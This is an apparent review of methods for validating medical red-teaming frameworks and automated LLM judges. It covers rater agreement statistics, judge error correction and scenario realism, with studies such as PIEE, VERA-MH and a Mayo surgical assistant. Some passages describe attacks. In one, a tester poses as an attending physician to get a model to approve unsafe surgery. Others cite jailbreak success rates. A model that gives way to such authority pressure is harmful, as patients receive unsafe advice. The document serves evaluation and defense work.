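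The choice of judge can change which of two models appears more vulnerable, as results in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) show. With a rule-based judge, the paper's attack had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this problem, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system.

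### One answer, two verdicts

Trabilsy and colleagues illustrate PIEE with the case of a 40-year-old woman due to have elective nose surgery (rhinoplasty). She has diabetes, has been forgetting her medication and has a haemoglobin A1c of 9%, which indicates poor glucose control over roughly the past three months. The tester poses as the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge, and tells the model that surgery can go ahead because her diabetes seems to be under control. The model replies that the final decision belongs to the attending but that, ideally, "optimizing blood glucose control would be recommended prior to surgery".

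Trabilsy and colleagues counted this as a failure because the model did not firmly oppose the operation, and they concluded that the model was biased towards authority. Another careful team could pass the same answer. Writing out the vulnerability, the success criterion, the population of cases and the decision the result would inform helps show why.

The suspected vulnerability is that the model gives way when a senior doctor proposes an unsafe elective operation. At least two criteria for judging this are reasonable. Under a warning rule, the attack succeeds if the reply fails to recommend better glucose control before surgery. The model made that recommendation, so it passes. Under a postponement rule, the attack succeeds unless the reply clearly advises the surgeon to delay. The model fails this test because "ideally" makes the delay sound optional and the opening words could read as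 permission.

If the model gave this reply in 100 similar cases, its attack success rate would be 0% under the warning rule and 100% under the postponement rule. Raters could agree perfectly under either rule. Small changes in wording also matter. Trabilsy and colleagues print another version of the reply that urges "optimal surgical conditions" but never mentions glucose, and that version would fail both rules.

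The population might be adults with diabetes awaiting elective surgery whose A1c is above the hospital's limit and whose surgeon wants to proceed. A team could draw such cases from preoperative records, covering different operations and A1c readings. The team would also need to state the limit, since the right reply may differ between a patient just above it and one far above it. Trabilsy and colleagues call poorly controlled diabetes a clear contraindication under clinical guidelines, but they don't name a guideline or a threshold.

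Diagnosing authority bias requires a further test in which only the speaker's role changes. Trabilsy and colleagues also tried the case with a resident (a doctor in specialist training) and a medical student, but they changed the questions too. The resident proposed giving the patient a thyroid drug and then operating, and the model firmly advised postponing until her A1c was below 7.5%. The firmer reply fits the authority explanation, but the unjustified drug could also account for it. The student asked why blood sugar mattered at all, and the model advised respecting the attending's authority if the attending approved the operation.

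The choice between the two rules should depend on how the hospital will use the model. If it wants a drafting aid for surgeons, and an anaesthetist reviews every patient, the warning rule may be enough. If the model's reply is the last check before surgery, the postponement rule is safer. Under either rule, this single reply is at most an example of what the model can do, and it can't show how often the model gives way or whether a different model would do better.

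### Matching the evidence to the stakes

Medical device regulators already tie evidence to a specific decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a voluntary programme for tools that help evaluate devices, such as patient questionnaires or artificial tissue for testing scanners. *Qualification of Medical Device Development Tools* (2023) explains how a tool can become "qualified". FDA reviewers then accept it without re-examining its suitability each time, but only within a stated context of use. The equivalent for a red-teaming framework is its intended use, meaning the decision, system, users and setting for which people will rely on its results.

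A developer seeking FDA qualification for a tool has to state what it measures, what its limits are, who will use it and how, and at which stage of development. The developer also proposes performance criteria, such as accuracy or consistency across sites, and the results that would satisfy them. If the tool falls short, FDA may decline to qualify it or suggest a different context of use. A narrow intended use for PIEE might be to find cases where a named model fails to advise one hospital's surgeons to postpone elective operations, before the hospital decides whether to run a supervised pilot. Evidence for that use would not justify applying PIEE to a suicide-prevention chatbot.

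FDA may want more evidence for a tool that covers many types of device than for one that covers a single type. It also considers how severe the consequences of a wrong decision would be, how likely the tool is to mislead, and whether other information would reduce the risk. Qualifying a tool does not clear any device for sale.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' V&V 40 standard, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), gives engineers a more explicit way to decide how much evidence they need. It covers computer models of medical devices, such as a simulation of whether a metal implant will crack. The more a decision relies on the model, and the worse the consequences of an error, the more credible the model must be. FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023)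 builds on this standard, and FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan explained the steps in the agency's 2024 webinar of the same name.

The developer begins with a question of interest, which must be narrow. "Is the device safe?" is too broad, but "Does it resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load?" is specific enough. The developer then states the model's context of use and assesses the model's risk, which has two components. Model influence is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is the harm that could follow from a wrong decision, including how likely that harm is.

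The developer then lists levels of rigour for each part of the evidence and picks a level that fits the risk. For example, a validation experiment might test one physical sample, several, or a statistically meaningful number, and a medium risk could justify testing several. Before collecting the evidence, the developer explains why the plan should be sufficient, and afterwards judges whether the results are sufficient.

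In red teaming, the framework corresponds to the simulation and the chatbot to the implant. Influence is then how much a decision depends on the framework's results rather than on other evidence, such as a supervised pilot. The scheme might apply to the preoperative model as follows.

| Decision | Claim | Influence of the framework | Consequence of an error | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
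| Choose examples for staff training | A failure can occur | High | Low | A few replies that clinicians confirm as unsafe and that recur on repeat runs |
| Pick one of two models for a pilot in which an anaesthetist checks every case | One model is safer than the other | Medium | Low to medium | The same cases and number of attempts for both models, and the judge's error rates on each |
| Let the model clear patients without further review | Serious failures are rare | High, unless there is other strong evidence | High | Many cases that resemble real use, tests on known faults, and results from supervised use |

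This is an adaptation, and the two schemes do not fully carry over. FDA's credibility guidance covers models built on physical or biological principles and excludes stand-alone machine learning, but ASME's subcommittee considers V&V 40 general enough for other disciplines. According to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), FDA also applies context of use, model influence and decision consequence to AI models that companies use to support drug submissions.

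A bigger difficulty is that V&V 40 relies on engineering judgement, not a quantitative method, to decide how much evidence is enough, so a developer could choose levels of rigour that match the evidence already in hand. FDA recommends that device manufacturers submit their plan for comment before they carry it out. A hospital could do something similar by asking independent clinicians to approve the claim, the success criterion and the required evidence before anyone sees the results. They should also consider the harm from false alarms. Decision consequence usually refers to harm from a wrong decision to rely on a device, so a framework that wrongly flags a useful model as unsafe may look low-risk unless someone counts the patients who would have benefited from the model.

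## Testing whether clinicians and automated judges score alike

A success criterion is useful only if clinicians who apply it separately usually reach the same verdict. Their shared verdict can then serve as a reference standard for checking a judge model, which would otherwise have no stable verdict to match. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reviewed 71 studies in which people rated language models' answers about health. The panels generally had five members or fewer, and many used a rubric the researchers had devised themselves.

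### How to collect the ratings

Before they start, raters should train by reading the rubric together, scoring practice responses and discussing where they differed. The practice responses should stay out of the study, because raters will remember the answers they agreed on. More training usually raises agreement, but the result then applies only to raters with similar training, so a team should report how much training it gave.

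Raters should score without knowing which model wrote a response, how the judge model scored it or what their colleagues decided. At least two clinicians need to score each response, because with only one rating the team can't tell whether a case is hard or the rater is unusual. The team should calculate agreement before raters discuss their scores, because nearly everyone agrees afterwards and the figure is then little evidence of whether the rubric works.

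Having raters score some responses twice also helps. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, 2025) describes physicians at John Snow Labs repeating their ratings after two weeks without seeing their earlier answers. If clinicians often contradict themselves, the rubric is probably unclear. If each clinician is consistent but they differ from one another, they may hold different views of good care.

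Someone should then read the responses on which raters disagreed and ask the raters why. A rater may have overlooked a sentence, or the rubric may allow two readings. Rewriting the rubric can fix an ambiguity, but the team then needs to test the new wording on fresh responses, because it was written to suit the old ones.

The team has to resolve the remaining disagreements into a single verdict for each response, either by majority vote or by discussion. It should record which verdicts were split, because a judge model's disagreement with a 2–1 verdict is weaker evidence of an error than its disagreement with a unanimous one.

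The team tests the judge model last. It settles the model's instructions on a separate set of responses, then runs the model on the reference set and reports its sensitivity and specificity. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) follows this order for chatbots' replies to users with psychosis. The researchers developed criteria with psychologists and psychiatrists, measured how well the raters agreed and built a consensus dataset as the standard for the judge models.

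### Choosing a measure of agreement

Percent agreement is the simplest measure and often the most flattering. Suppose two clinicians each score 100 responses as follows.

| | Second clinician: unsafe | Second clinician: safe |
|---|---|---|
| First clinician: unsafe | 2 | 4 |
| First clinician: safe | 4 | 90 |

They agreed on 92 of the 100 responses. But each called only 6 unsafe, so they would have agreed on most responses even if they had assigned their labels at random. By chance, both would say "unsafe" for 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of responses and "safe" for 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36%, so the agreement expected by chance is about 88.7%.

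Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Cohen's kappa here is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The low value reflects a real problem, because when one clinician called a response unsafe, the other agreed only two times in six.

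Kappa also depends on how common unsafe responses are. If the clinicians had agreed that 46 responses were unsafe and 46 were safe, and had still split 4 and 4 on the rest, agreement would again be 92% but kappa would be 0.84. Kappas from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies have similar proportions of unsafe responses. A team that expects few unsafe responses can add more of them to the sample, and it should publish the full table of counts so that readers can see where the raters differed.

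Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and tolerates missing ratings, so it suits studies in which clinicians take turns. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

In the VERA-MH validation study, for example, three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations on five dimensions, which produced 450 sets of three ratings, or 1,350 pairs. The ratings differed in 229 pairs, or 16.96%. If the clinicians had assigned the four possible ratings at random, in the proportions they actually used, about 72.2% of pairs would have differed. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.1696/0.722, or about 0.77. A negative alpha means that raters disagreed more than they would by chance, which can happen when one is consistently stricter than another.

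In its basic form, alpha treats all disagreements alike, so a disagreement between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm" counts the same as one between "Best Practice" and "Suboptimal". Ordinal alpha and weighted kappa give larger disagreements more weight.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores, such as ratings from 1 to 10. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between responses rather than from the raters. Kocaman explains three main forms. The first is for studies in which different raters score different responses. The other two are for studies in which the same raters score every response. One of these applies when the raters represent a wider group of clinicians, and the other when they are the only raters of interest. Each form can describe the reliability of either a single rater's scores or the whole panel's average.

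A panel's average rating can be much more reliable than a single clinician's. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026), 31 clinicians checked the same 30 summaries. The median kappa between pairs of clinicians was 0.36, yet the ICC was 0.945. Deschepper and colleagues attribute the high ICC partly to the many layout questions, to which nearly everyone answered yes. Averaging could also explain it, because if one clinician's ratings have a reliability of 0.36, the usual formula for combining raters gives 0.946 for the average of 31. The single-rater figure is the relevant one for a hospital that plans to have one clinician review each response.

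An ordinary correlation is a poor substitute for the ICC because it doesn't detect consistent leniency. A judge model that scored every reply one point too high could still correlate perfectly with clinicians. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) reports that judge models broadly followed human ratings but inflated them. The correlations for SIM-VAIL would not have revealed such inflation.

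| Measure | Use it for | Watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | A first look at any set of categories | High values when nearly every response is safe |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters using categories | Low values when unsafe responses are rare |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Several raters, changing panels or missing ratings | The same effect of rarity, and whether the version used accounts for severity |
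| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Panel averages presented as if they described one rater |

### The VERA-MH validation study

Bentley and colleagues carried out most of the steps above. They used ten personas to simulate 30 conversations with each of three chatbots, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Six Spring Health clinicians with 8 to 21 years' experience took turns as raters. One psychologist and two counsellors or family therapists rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot they were reading. They filled in a form with 30 specific items, and their answers determined the rating on each dimension. After every 30 conversations, the team checked how well the raters agreed and gave them general feedback.

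The alpha of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82) passed the team's threshold of 0.70. All three clinicians gave the same rating in 336 of the 450 cases. In the most common disagreement, one clinician chose "Best Practice" and another chose "High Potential for Harm", the two ratings furthest apart. This accounted for 27.5% of the pairs that differed, or about 63 pairs, which is 5% of all pairs. The rubric probably contributed, since one item can decide a rating. Disagreement reached 34% on whether the chatbot had guided the user to human care properly, and Bentley and colleagues want clearer definitions there.

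The main judge model, GPT-4o, matched the clinicians' majority verdict with an alpha of 0.81 (0.75 to 0.87). The other three judges scored between 0.77 and 0.82. These scores don't show that GPT-4o was more reliable than the clinicians, because a majority verdict is steadier than one person's rating and therefore easier to match. When Bentley and colleagues counted GPT-4o as one more rater alongside the clinicians, alpha was 0.76. GPT-4o differed from individual clinicians in 232 of 1,350 comparisons, and the clinicians differed from each other in 229, so it scored much like another member of the same clinical team, which is a good result for an automated scorer.

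The judges did less well at finding the worst behaviour. If the consensus used "High Potential for Harm" about as often as individual clinicians did, there were roughly 107 such verdicts, and the judges, whose sensitivity was 77% to 85%, missed 16 to 24 of them. GPT-4o underrated serious harm 61 times and overrated it 53 times, so it did not lean towards caution overall. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also describe its disagreements as mostly cautious, because the most common was a "High Potential for Harm" rating where a clinician had chosen "Best Practice".

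Agreement also depended on which chatbot the judge was scoring. GPT-4o's alpha with the consensus was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Bias towards its own replies is probably not the main reason, because the other judges showed a similar pattern and the clinicians also agreed most about GPT-4o. In practice sessions, raters had been less consistent with chatbots that gave longer, more complicated replies. These differences make VERA-MH's judge less reliable for ranking several chatbots than for scoring one. The judge also agreed with clinicians more closely when the simulated user was at imminent risk and open about it than when the risk was lower or the user more guarded, which is when a chatbot is most likely to miss something.

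In Bentley and colleagues' study, clinicians gave the simulated users an average of 3.43 out of 5 for how believably they presented as people with mental health concerns, but only 2.89 for how realistically they communicated. These averages exclude one clinician who had helped write the personas. The communication score ranged from 2.52 when Claude Opus 4.1 played the user to 3.21 when Gemini 3 did. Raters complained most about repetition, and Spring Health has since given simulated users a memory of what they have already said.

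Clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the persona's intended level 71.6% of the time. In 53 of the 59 mismatches, they rated the risk lower than intended, so some conversations meant to test responses to serious danger may have tested responses to milder danger. Their ratings of openness matched only 36.5% of the time, though most of those mismatches were by one level. The judge seemed to agree with clinicians about equally well on more and less realistic conversations, which is mildly reassuring, but even the most realistic ones were simulations.

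The study's biggest weakness is that Spring Health supplied both the raters and the researchers, and all the researchers held equity in the company. Colleagues who share training, policies and attitudes to risk may agree more than clinicians from different organisations would. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge this and don't know whether the results would hold without such intensive training. They published the conversations, ratings and code, so an outside team could recruit its own clinicians to score the same 90 conversations at fairly modest cost.

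VERA-MH has also changed since the study. The version with 100 personas allows conversations of up to 30 turns instead of 20, and its judge answers the rubric's questions one at a time. Belli and colleagues cite the earlier agreement figures as a reason to trust this judge. The earlier study is relevant because the two rubrics have a lot in common, but the longer conversations and the new way of asking questions could both change the judge's errors. Running the new judge on the original 90 conversations would quickly show how much the new way of asking questions matters. Testing it on longer conversations would require new clinical ratings.

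### A judge tested on real patients' questions

PIEE's developers plan to measure agreement between raters at the Mayo Clinic. A separate study from the clinic avoids the problem of simulated patients. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge model on 1,285 real interactions with AIVA, an assistant that answers surgical patients' questions about matters such as fasting, medicines and recovery. The questions came from 112 patients in Minnesota and Florida between March and August 2026.

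Two physicians from a pool of three classified each interaction without seeing each other's verdicts, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The judge followed the same steps, deciding first whether the question was within AIVA's remit and then whether AIVA had properly answered it or, if it was outside that remit, properly declined. The team refined the judge's instructions on 132 simulated questions that two physicians had put to AIVA, then left them unchanged for the real ones. This matters because adjusting a judge to fit the test cases makes it look better than it is.

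The judge and the physicians agreed on which of four categories applied in 93.1% of interactions, with a kappa of 0.852 (0.823 to 0.882). When Collaco and colleagues reduced the categories to correct and incorrect, kappa was 0.837.

| | Physicians: incorrect | Physicians: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: incorrect | 322 | 50 |
| Judge: correct | 35 | 878 |

Collaco and colleagues treat a correct answer as the "positive" result, so their sensitivity of 94.6% is the share of correct answers that the judge passed (878 of 928). For someone looking for faults, the positive result is an incorrect answer. Sensitivity is then 90.2%, because the judge caught 322 of 357 incorrect answers, and the 94.6% becomes the specificity. A reader who took the published sensitivity as the share of faults caught would think the judge missed about 5% of them, when it missed about 10%.

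"Incorrect" also covers much more than dangerous answers. The physicians used it for incomplete answers, cases where AIVA found no relevant information, and needless advice to seek emergency care. They judged 27.8% of the interactions incorrect, but the main results don't show how many of those were potentially harmful or how many of the harmful ones the judge caught. A judge could catch most incomplete answers, which are presumably common, and still miss rare mistakes about medication.

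Some of the judge's 50 false flags may have been justified. In half of them, the judge marked the answer as not specific enough, which is partly a matter of taste. Another ten flagged generic or overcautious emergency advice. The physicians' own rules counted unnecessary emergency advice as incorrect, so in some of those ten the judge may have applied the rules more strictly than the physicians did. Collaco and colleagues report the physicians' initial agreement with each other in an appendix, but it belongs beside the judge's results because it shows how consistent the reference standard was.

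Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash powered both AIVA and the judge. If the model is wrong about wound care, it may give bad advice as the assistant and then approve it as the judge. The physicians would have caught some of these cases, so the 90.2% already includes them. That figure remains a fair estimate for this pairing, but it might not apply if either model changed. The study also does not show whether a different judge would have caught more of the 35 missed errors. Running another company's model on the same interactions would be a simple test.

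Patients averaged about 11 interactions each. Collaco and colleagues analysed these interactions as if they were independent, and acknowledge that this may make the confidence intervals too narrow. One patient's questions tend to concern the same operation, so a judge that misjudges one may misjudge several. If the correlation within patients were 0.1, for instance, the interval for overall agreement would widen from 91.7–94.5% to roughly 91–95%. This wouldn't change the broad conclusion, but the interval could widen further if a few patients asked most of the questions.

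### How judge errors distort a failure rate

The judge estimated that AIVA failed 28.9% of the time, close to the physicians' estimate of 27.8%. The match was partly luck, because the judge missed 35 incorrect answers and wrongly flagged 50 correct ones, and these errors nearly cancelled out.

The judge's errors would not cancel out if failures were rare. Suppose only 2% of an assistant's answers were bad and the judge made errors at the same rates. Of 1,000 answers, the judge would flag 18 of the 20 bad ones and about 53 of the 980 good ones. The measured failure rate would be 7.1%, more than three times the true rate, and about three in four flags would be false.

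The Rogan–Gladen correction adjusts for this. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two ways in which a judge can come to flag an answer:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first term is the bad answers the judge catches, and the second is the good answers it wrongly flags. Solving for the true rate gives the formula Pan and colleagues used for their hallucination rate. With the figures above, (0.0708 + 0.9461 − 1) / (0.9020 + 0.9461 − 1) gives the true rate of 2%.

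Nobody knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly, and small errors in them can change the corrected failure rate a lot when failures are rare. The Mayo study's 95% interval for specificity, as the term is used here, runs from 93.2% to 96.1%. The corrected failure rate would be 0.3% at the bottom of that range and 3.7% at the top. A hospital might well approve an assistant with the lower rate and reject one with the higher. If the observed rate falls below the judge's false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative failure rate.

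Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. They also examine when to use a judge instead of relying on human scores alone. A team with a fixed number of human reviews can use them to measure the judge's errors and then have the judge score an almost unlimited number of answers, or it can have people score a random sample of answers and not use the judge.

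For rare failures, human review alone often gives a more precise estimate than a corrected judge. If physicians reviewed 1,285 new answers and 2% were bad, the 95% interval would be about 1.2% to 2.8%, compared with 0.3% to 3.7% from the corrected judge. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with 92% sensitivity and specificity is more precise than human review alone only when the true failure rate is between about 12% and 88%. Human review was also more precise than all seven judge models they tested on comparisons of chatbots' answers from the website Chatbot Arena. On an easier set of questions, a judge met their condition for doing better than human review alone.

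Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if bad answers become more or less common after the team has checked the judge, but it can fail if the kind of bad answer changes. Suppose the 2% were subtle dosing errors and the judge caught only 60% of them. A team that still assumed the judge caught 90.2% would get a corrected rate of about 1.3%, which is a third too low.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a team can bias comparisons between models by measuring the judge's errors once and applying the same correction to every model. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge measured failure rates of 60% and 46% for two equally safe systems. Correcting both rates with the judge's average sensitivity and specificity across the two systems would give about 62% and 38%, widening the false gap from 14 points to about 23. Checking the judge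 separately on each model avoids this but takes more human ratings.

Even a perfect correction adjusts only the overall rate and doesn't identify which flags are false. A team that wants to fix individual failures still needs clinicians to read the flagged answers and a random sample of those the judge passed.

### Why agreement does not make a framework valid

Sensitivity, specificity and the Rogan–Gladen correction all treat the clinicians' verdict as the truth. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this assumption in mental health. After a 90-minute training session, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written each response. The single-rater ICC ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the qualities, and a value below 0.40 is conventionally considered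 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on hallucinations and suicide, although the average gap was only about 0.14 of a point larger for suicide than for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, the topic with the least disagreement.

The psychiatrists differed most on whether responses respected the limits of an AI, where alpha was −0.203. One gave 92% of the responses a score of 2 and explained in an interview that a response earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. They disagreed because they had different standards, not because either was careless. A longer training session might have taught them to give the same score without changing either one's mind.

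Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects distinct clinical philosophies, not measurement error. The interviews support this explanation for disagreement about an AI's limits, but the case is weaker for harm. The paper first describes 5 as the best score on every scale, then later treats high harm scores as meaning more harm. If the psychiatrists were also unsure which way the harm scales ran, some of their disagreement came from that confusion. The responses may also have been fairly similar in quality, which lowers an ICC because raters have fewer real differences to detect.

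VERA-MH's clinicians still agreed with each other far more than the psychiatrists did, with an alpha of 0.77. Their conversations varied more, with "High Potential for Harm" chosen in 24% of ratings and "Best Practice" in 31%. The VERA-MH raters also worked for the same company and received feedback during the study. They answered specific questions about what the chatbot did, whereas the psychiatrists scored broad qualities such as empathy. The specific questions probably made a large difference, since Belli and colleagues report that breaking the rubric into separate items made clinicians more consistent with each other and with the judge.

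However, a specific rubric can produce agreement by settling a disputed question in advance. VERA-MH rates a chatbot "Suboptimal" if it never discloses or reminds the user that it is an AI. Jafari and colleagues' two psychiatrists could agree every time by following that rule, even though one of them thinks the reminder is unnecessary. Their agreement would show that the rule is clear, but not that reminders protect suicidal users. The third psychiatrist in the study worried that a safe but cold or generic reply might lead someone to close the chat and not try again. Which effect is stronger depends on what users do next, and transcripts don't record that.

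Clinicians can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. Rating a chatbot's reply is probably easier than predicting suicide, but raters still have to judge how much danger the user is in to decide whether the reply was adequate. If they all overlook the same warning sign, a judge model that also overlooks it will be counted as correct.

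Jafari and colleagues recommend preserving experts' disagreements instead of averaging them. A validation study can do this and still keep a reference standard by reporting the judge's sensitivity separately for harms that every clinician recognised and harms that only a majority recognised. A judge that misses many of the unanimous cases is unfit for use. For the split cases, the hospital or developer should openly decide which standard of care the framework should enforce before using a rubric or majority vote to settle them.

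## Testing whether the scenarios resemble real clinical use

Clinicians and a judge model can agree on how to score a conversation that no real patient would have. In VERA-MH, for example, clinicians agreed well on their ratings even though they found the simulated users' messages fairly unrealistic. A validation study therefore needs to check the scenarios as well as the scoring. A plausibility check tests whether each scenario could occur in the intended use. A coverage check tests whether the whole set includes the harms and users that matter. A set of 500 lifelike messages about chest pain, all from English-speaking adults, would pass the plausibility check but fail the coverage check because it leaves out other symptoms, children, and people who speak other languages.

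### How plausible published tests are

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies, dated January 2023 to September 2025, of whether medical language models still perform well when testers alter the input. The most common alteration, used in 49% of the studies, was a misleading prompt, which adds confusing or contradictory information to a case. Adversarial prompts, designed to exploit a weakness in the model, appeared in 39%. Fewer studies varied the clinical context (12%) or removed parts of the prompt (6%), and some used more than one method.

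Of the 33 studies, 11 used only plausible scenarios, 3 used a mix, and 19 used implausible ones. In 15 of those 19, the tester set out to deceive the model, for instance by asking it to explain why a wrong answer was right. Another three used formats that don't occur in clinics, such as text with the key medical words masked out, and one swapped the patient's gender.

Experts from the relevant field took part in 19 of the 33 studies (58%), but only 8 of those 19 (42%) were plausible. Chang and colleagues see this as a sign of a disconnect between expertise and test design. Their data also support a more favourable reading, because only 3 of the other 14 studies (21%) were plausible, though the numbers are too small to show that experts caused the difference.

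The review's main criticism is that researchers have concentrated on worst-case technical weaknesses, so their results can't show how a model performs in routine care. Nearly all the studies also tested isolated prompts, whereas a clinician revises a diagnosis as information arrives. Chang and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too weak to support deployment decisions. They recommend combining adversarial tests with plausible ones and involving clinicians from choosing the problem to interpreting the results.

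Their definition of plausibility needs some adjustment before a validation team can use it. It covers what a practising clinician might ask, so it doesn't suit a chatbot for patients. It also depends partly on the tester's intent, but a red teamer and a careless surgeon could give a model the same false statement that a patient's diabetes is under control. A team should judge whether someone in the intended setting could write the message, whatever the tester's motive.

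### Checking individual scenarios

One direct test of plausibility is to mix real and constructed cases and ask clinicians who had no part in writing the scenarios to label each case real or constructed. The two sets need to match in topic and layout, because otherwise clinicians can tell them apart without considering realism. For example, if the real cases contain placeholders where names used to be, the constructed ones should too. The clinicians also give a reason for each label, which shows the writers what to fix.

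If clinicians asked to sort real cases from constructed ones do no better than chance, the constructed cases are hard to tell from real ones. But a small study can't establish this. If the clinicians sort 55 of 100 cases correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 65%, so they might be guessing or spotting a fair number of fakes. Including a few obviously artificial cases helps show that they are paying attention. No published clinical framework discussed so far reports this kind of test.

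Making a scenario sound natural can also change its medical content. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a language model rewrite the ChatGPT Health cases in patients' words. A physician who had not seen any model's answers then checked whether each rewrite kept the original's facts, clinical sense and urgency, and scored how much it sounded like a patient. Of the 60 rewrites, 53 scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for sounding like a patient, but the team had to replace eight because the urgency or content had changed. Checking only for realism would probably have missed some of those eight.

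A team with access to de-identified logs can also compare the scenarios with a random sample of real conversations, coding both on the same form for the length of the first message, the facts it omits, the language, and whether the writer is the patient or a relative. For example, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write users' messages, with instructions to include every fact needed for triage. The messages had a median length of 564 words. If logs showed that real first messages were much shorter and often left out the deciding symptom, the test would measure an easier task than the one chatbots face.

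A new product has no logs, so its developers may have to use messages to a nurse helpline or patient portal instead. Any log also leaves out people who gave up on the service or never tried it, so a close match with the logs doesn't show that the scenarios cover all potential users.

### Checking the whole set

The source of a team's test cases affects what those cases cover. *Triage Performance Across Large Language Models, ChatGPT, and Untrained Doctors* (Masanneck, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) used 124 cases from one randomly chosen day in a German emergency department. This gives a fair picture of a day's work but may miss rare disasters. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* instead built its cases from reports of harm, and about three-quarters of the patients needed immediate care. Such cases are good for finding dangerous errors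 but can't reliably show how often errors occur.

A coverage grid shows what either approach has left out. Each row is a harm, each column is a group of users, and each setting has its own grid. A hospital testing a chatbot for people recovering from surgery might start with the following grid for evenings, when no nurse is on duty. Each cell gives a number of scenarios, invented for this example.

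| Harm | Patient writing in English | Patient writing in Spanish | Relative writing for a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed emergency | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong advice about medicines | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Missed suicide risk | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Needless emergency visit | 10 | 0 | 2 |

The set has 58 scenarios, but 50 of them come from one group of users. Every empty cell needs either scenarios or a written reason for leaving it empty. Nearly empty cells are also a problem, because a few scenarios can easily miss a fault. If the chatbot fails on one in ten scenarios of a given kind, testing two would miss the fault 81% of the time, while testing 20 would miss it 12%.

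The psychiatric triage study used such a grid. Two psychiatrists crossed nine kinds of presentation, such as depression or psychosis, with nine kinds of risk, such as self-harm or self-neglect, and chose 28 of the 81 combinations. For each, a language model wrote four vignettes (short written cases), one at each level of urgency, making 112. Across 15 chatbots, 23 of 415 responses to emergency vignettes (5.5%) recommended care that was not urgent enough. The grid helped locate these failures, 17 of which concerned a worsening mental state. Chatbots often recognised the deterioration but reasoned that it was not an emergency because the person was not suicidal or violent.

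The grid may leave out combinations that are nearly always emergencies, because the psychiatrists chose ones that could plausibly range from routine to emergency. It also has only one vignette per combination and urgency level, so it is hard to know whether a failure reflects the combination or the wording. When 50 clinicians independently rated the vignettes, they reached a clear consensus on 11 of those meant to need care within a week, and they placed five of these 11 in the more urgent 24–48 hour category. A team should therefore ask clinicians to place scenarios in the grid without seeing the intended cell.

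Checking the grid won't show which harms the developers left out, so people outside the team should review it, such as patients, interpreters, helpline nurses and clinicians from other hospitals. They should list the harms they would expect before they see the team's list, because seeing it first would influence their answers. Suppose the developers list 20 harms, the outsiders list 15, and 10 appear on both lists, making 25 different harms. A method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations would put the total at 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, so about five would still be missing. The method assumes that the groups work independently, but groups with similar training tend to overlook the same harms, so the true number missing is probably higher.

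### The ChatGPT Health triage test

The dispute over ChatGPT Health concerns both how plausible the test scenarios are and how much of real clinical use they cover. OpenAI launched the product on 7 January 2026, and Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it through its web interface from 9 to 11 January. They wrote 30 scenarios covering 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They tested each of these 60 versions in 16 variations, which produced 960 responses. The variations differed in the patient's race and sex, in whether family or friends made a misleading comment, and in whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as poor insurance.

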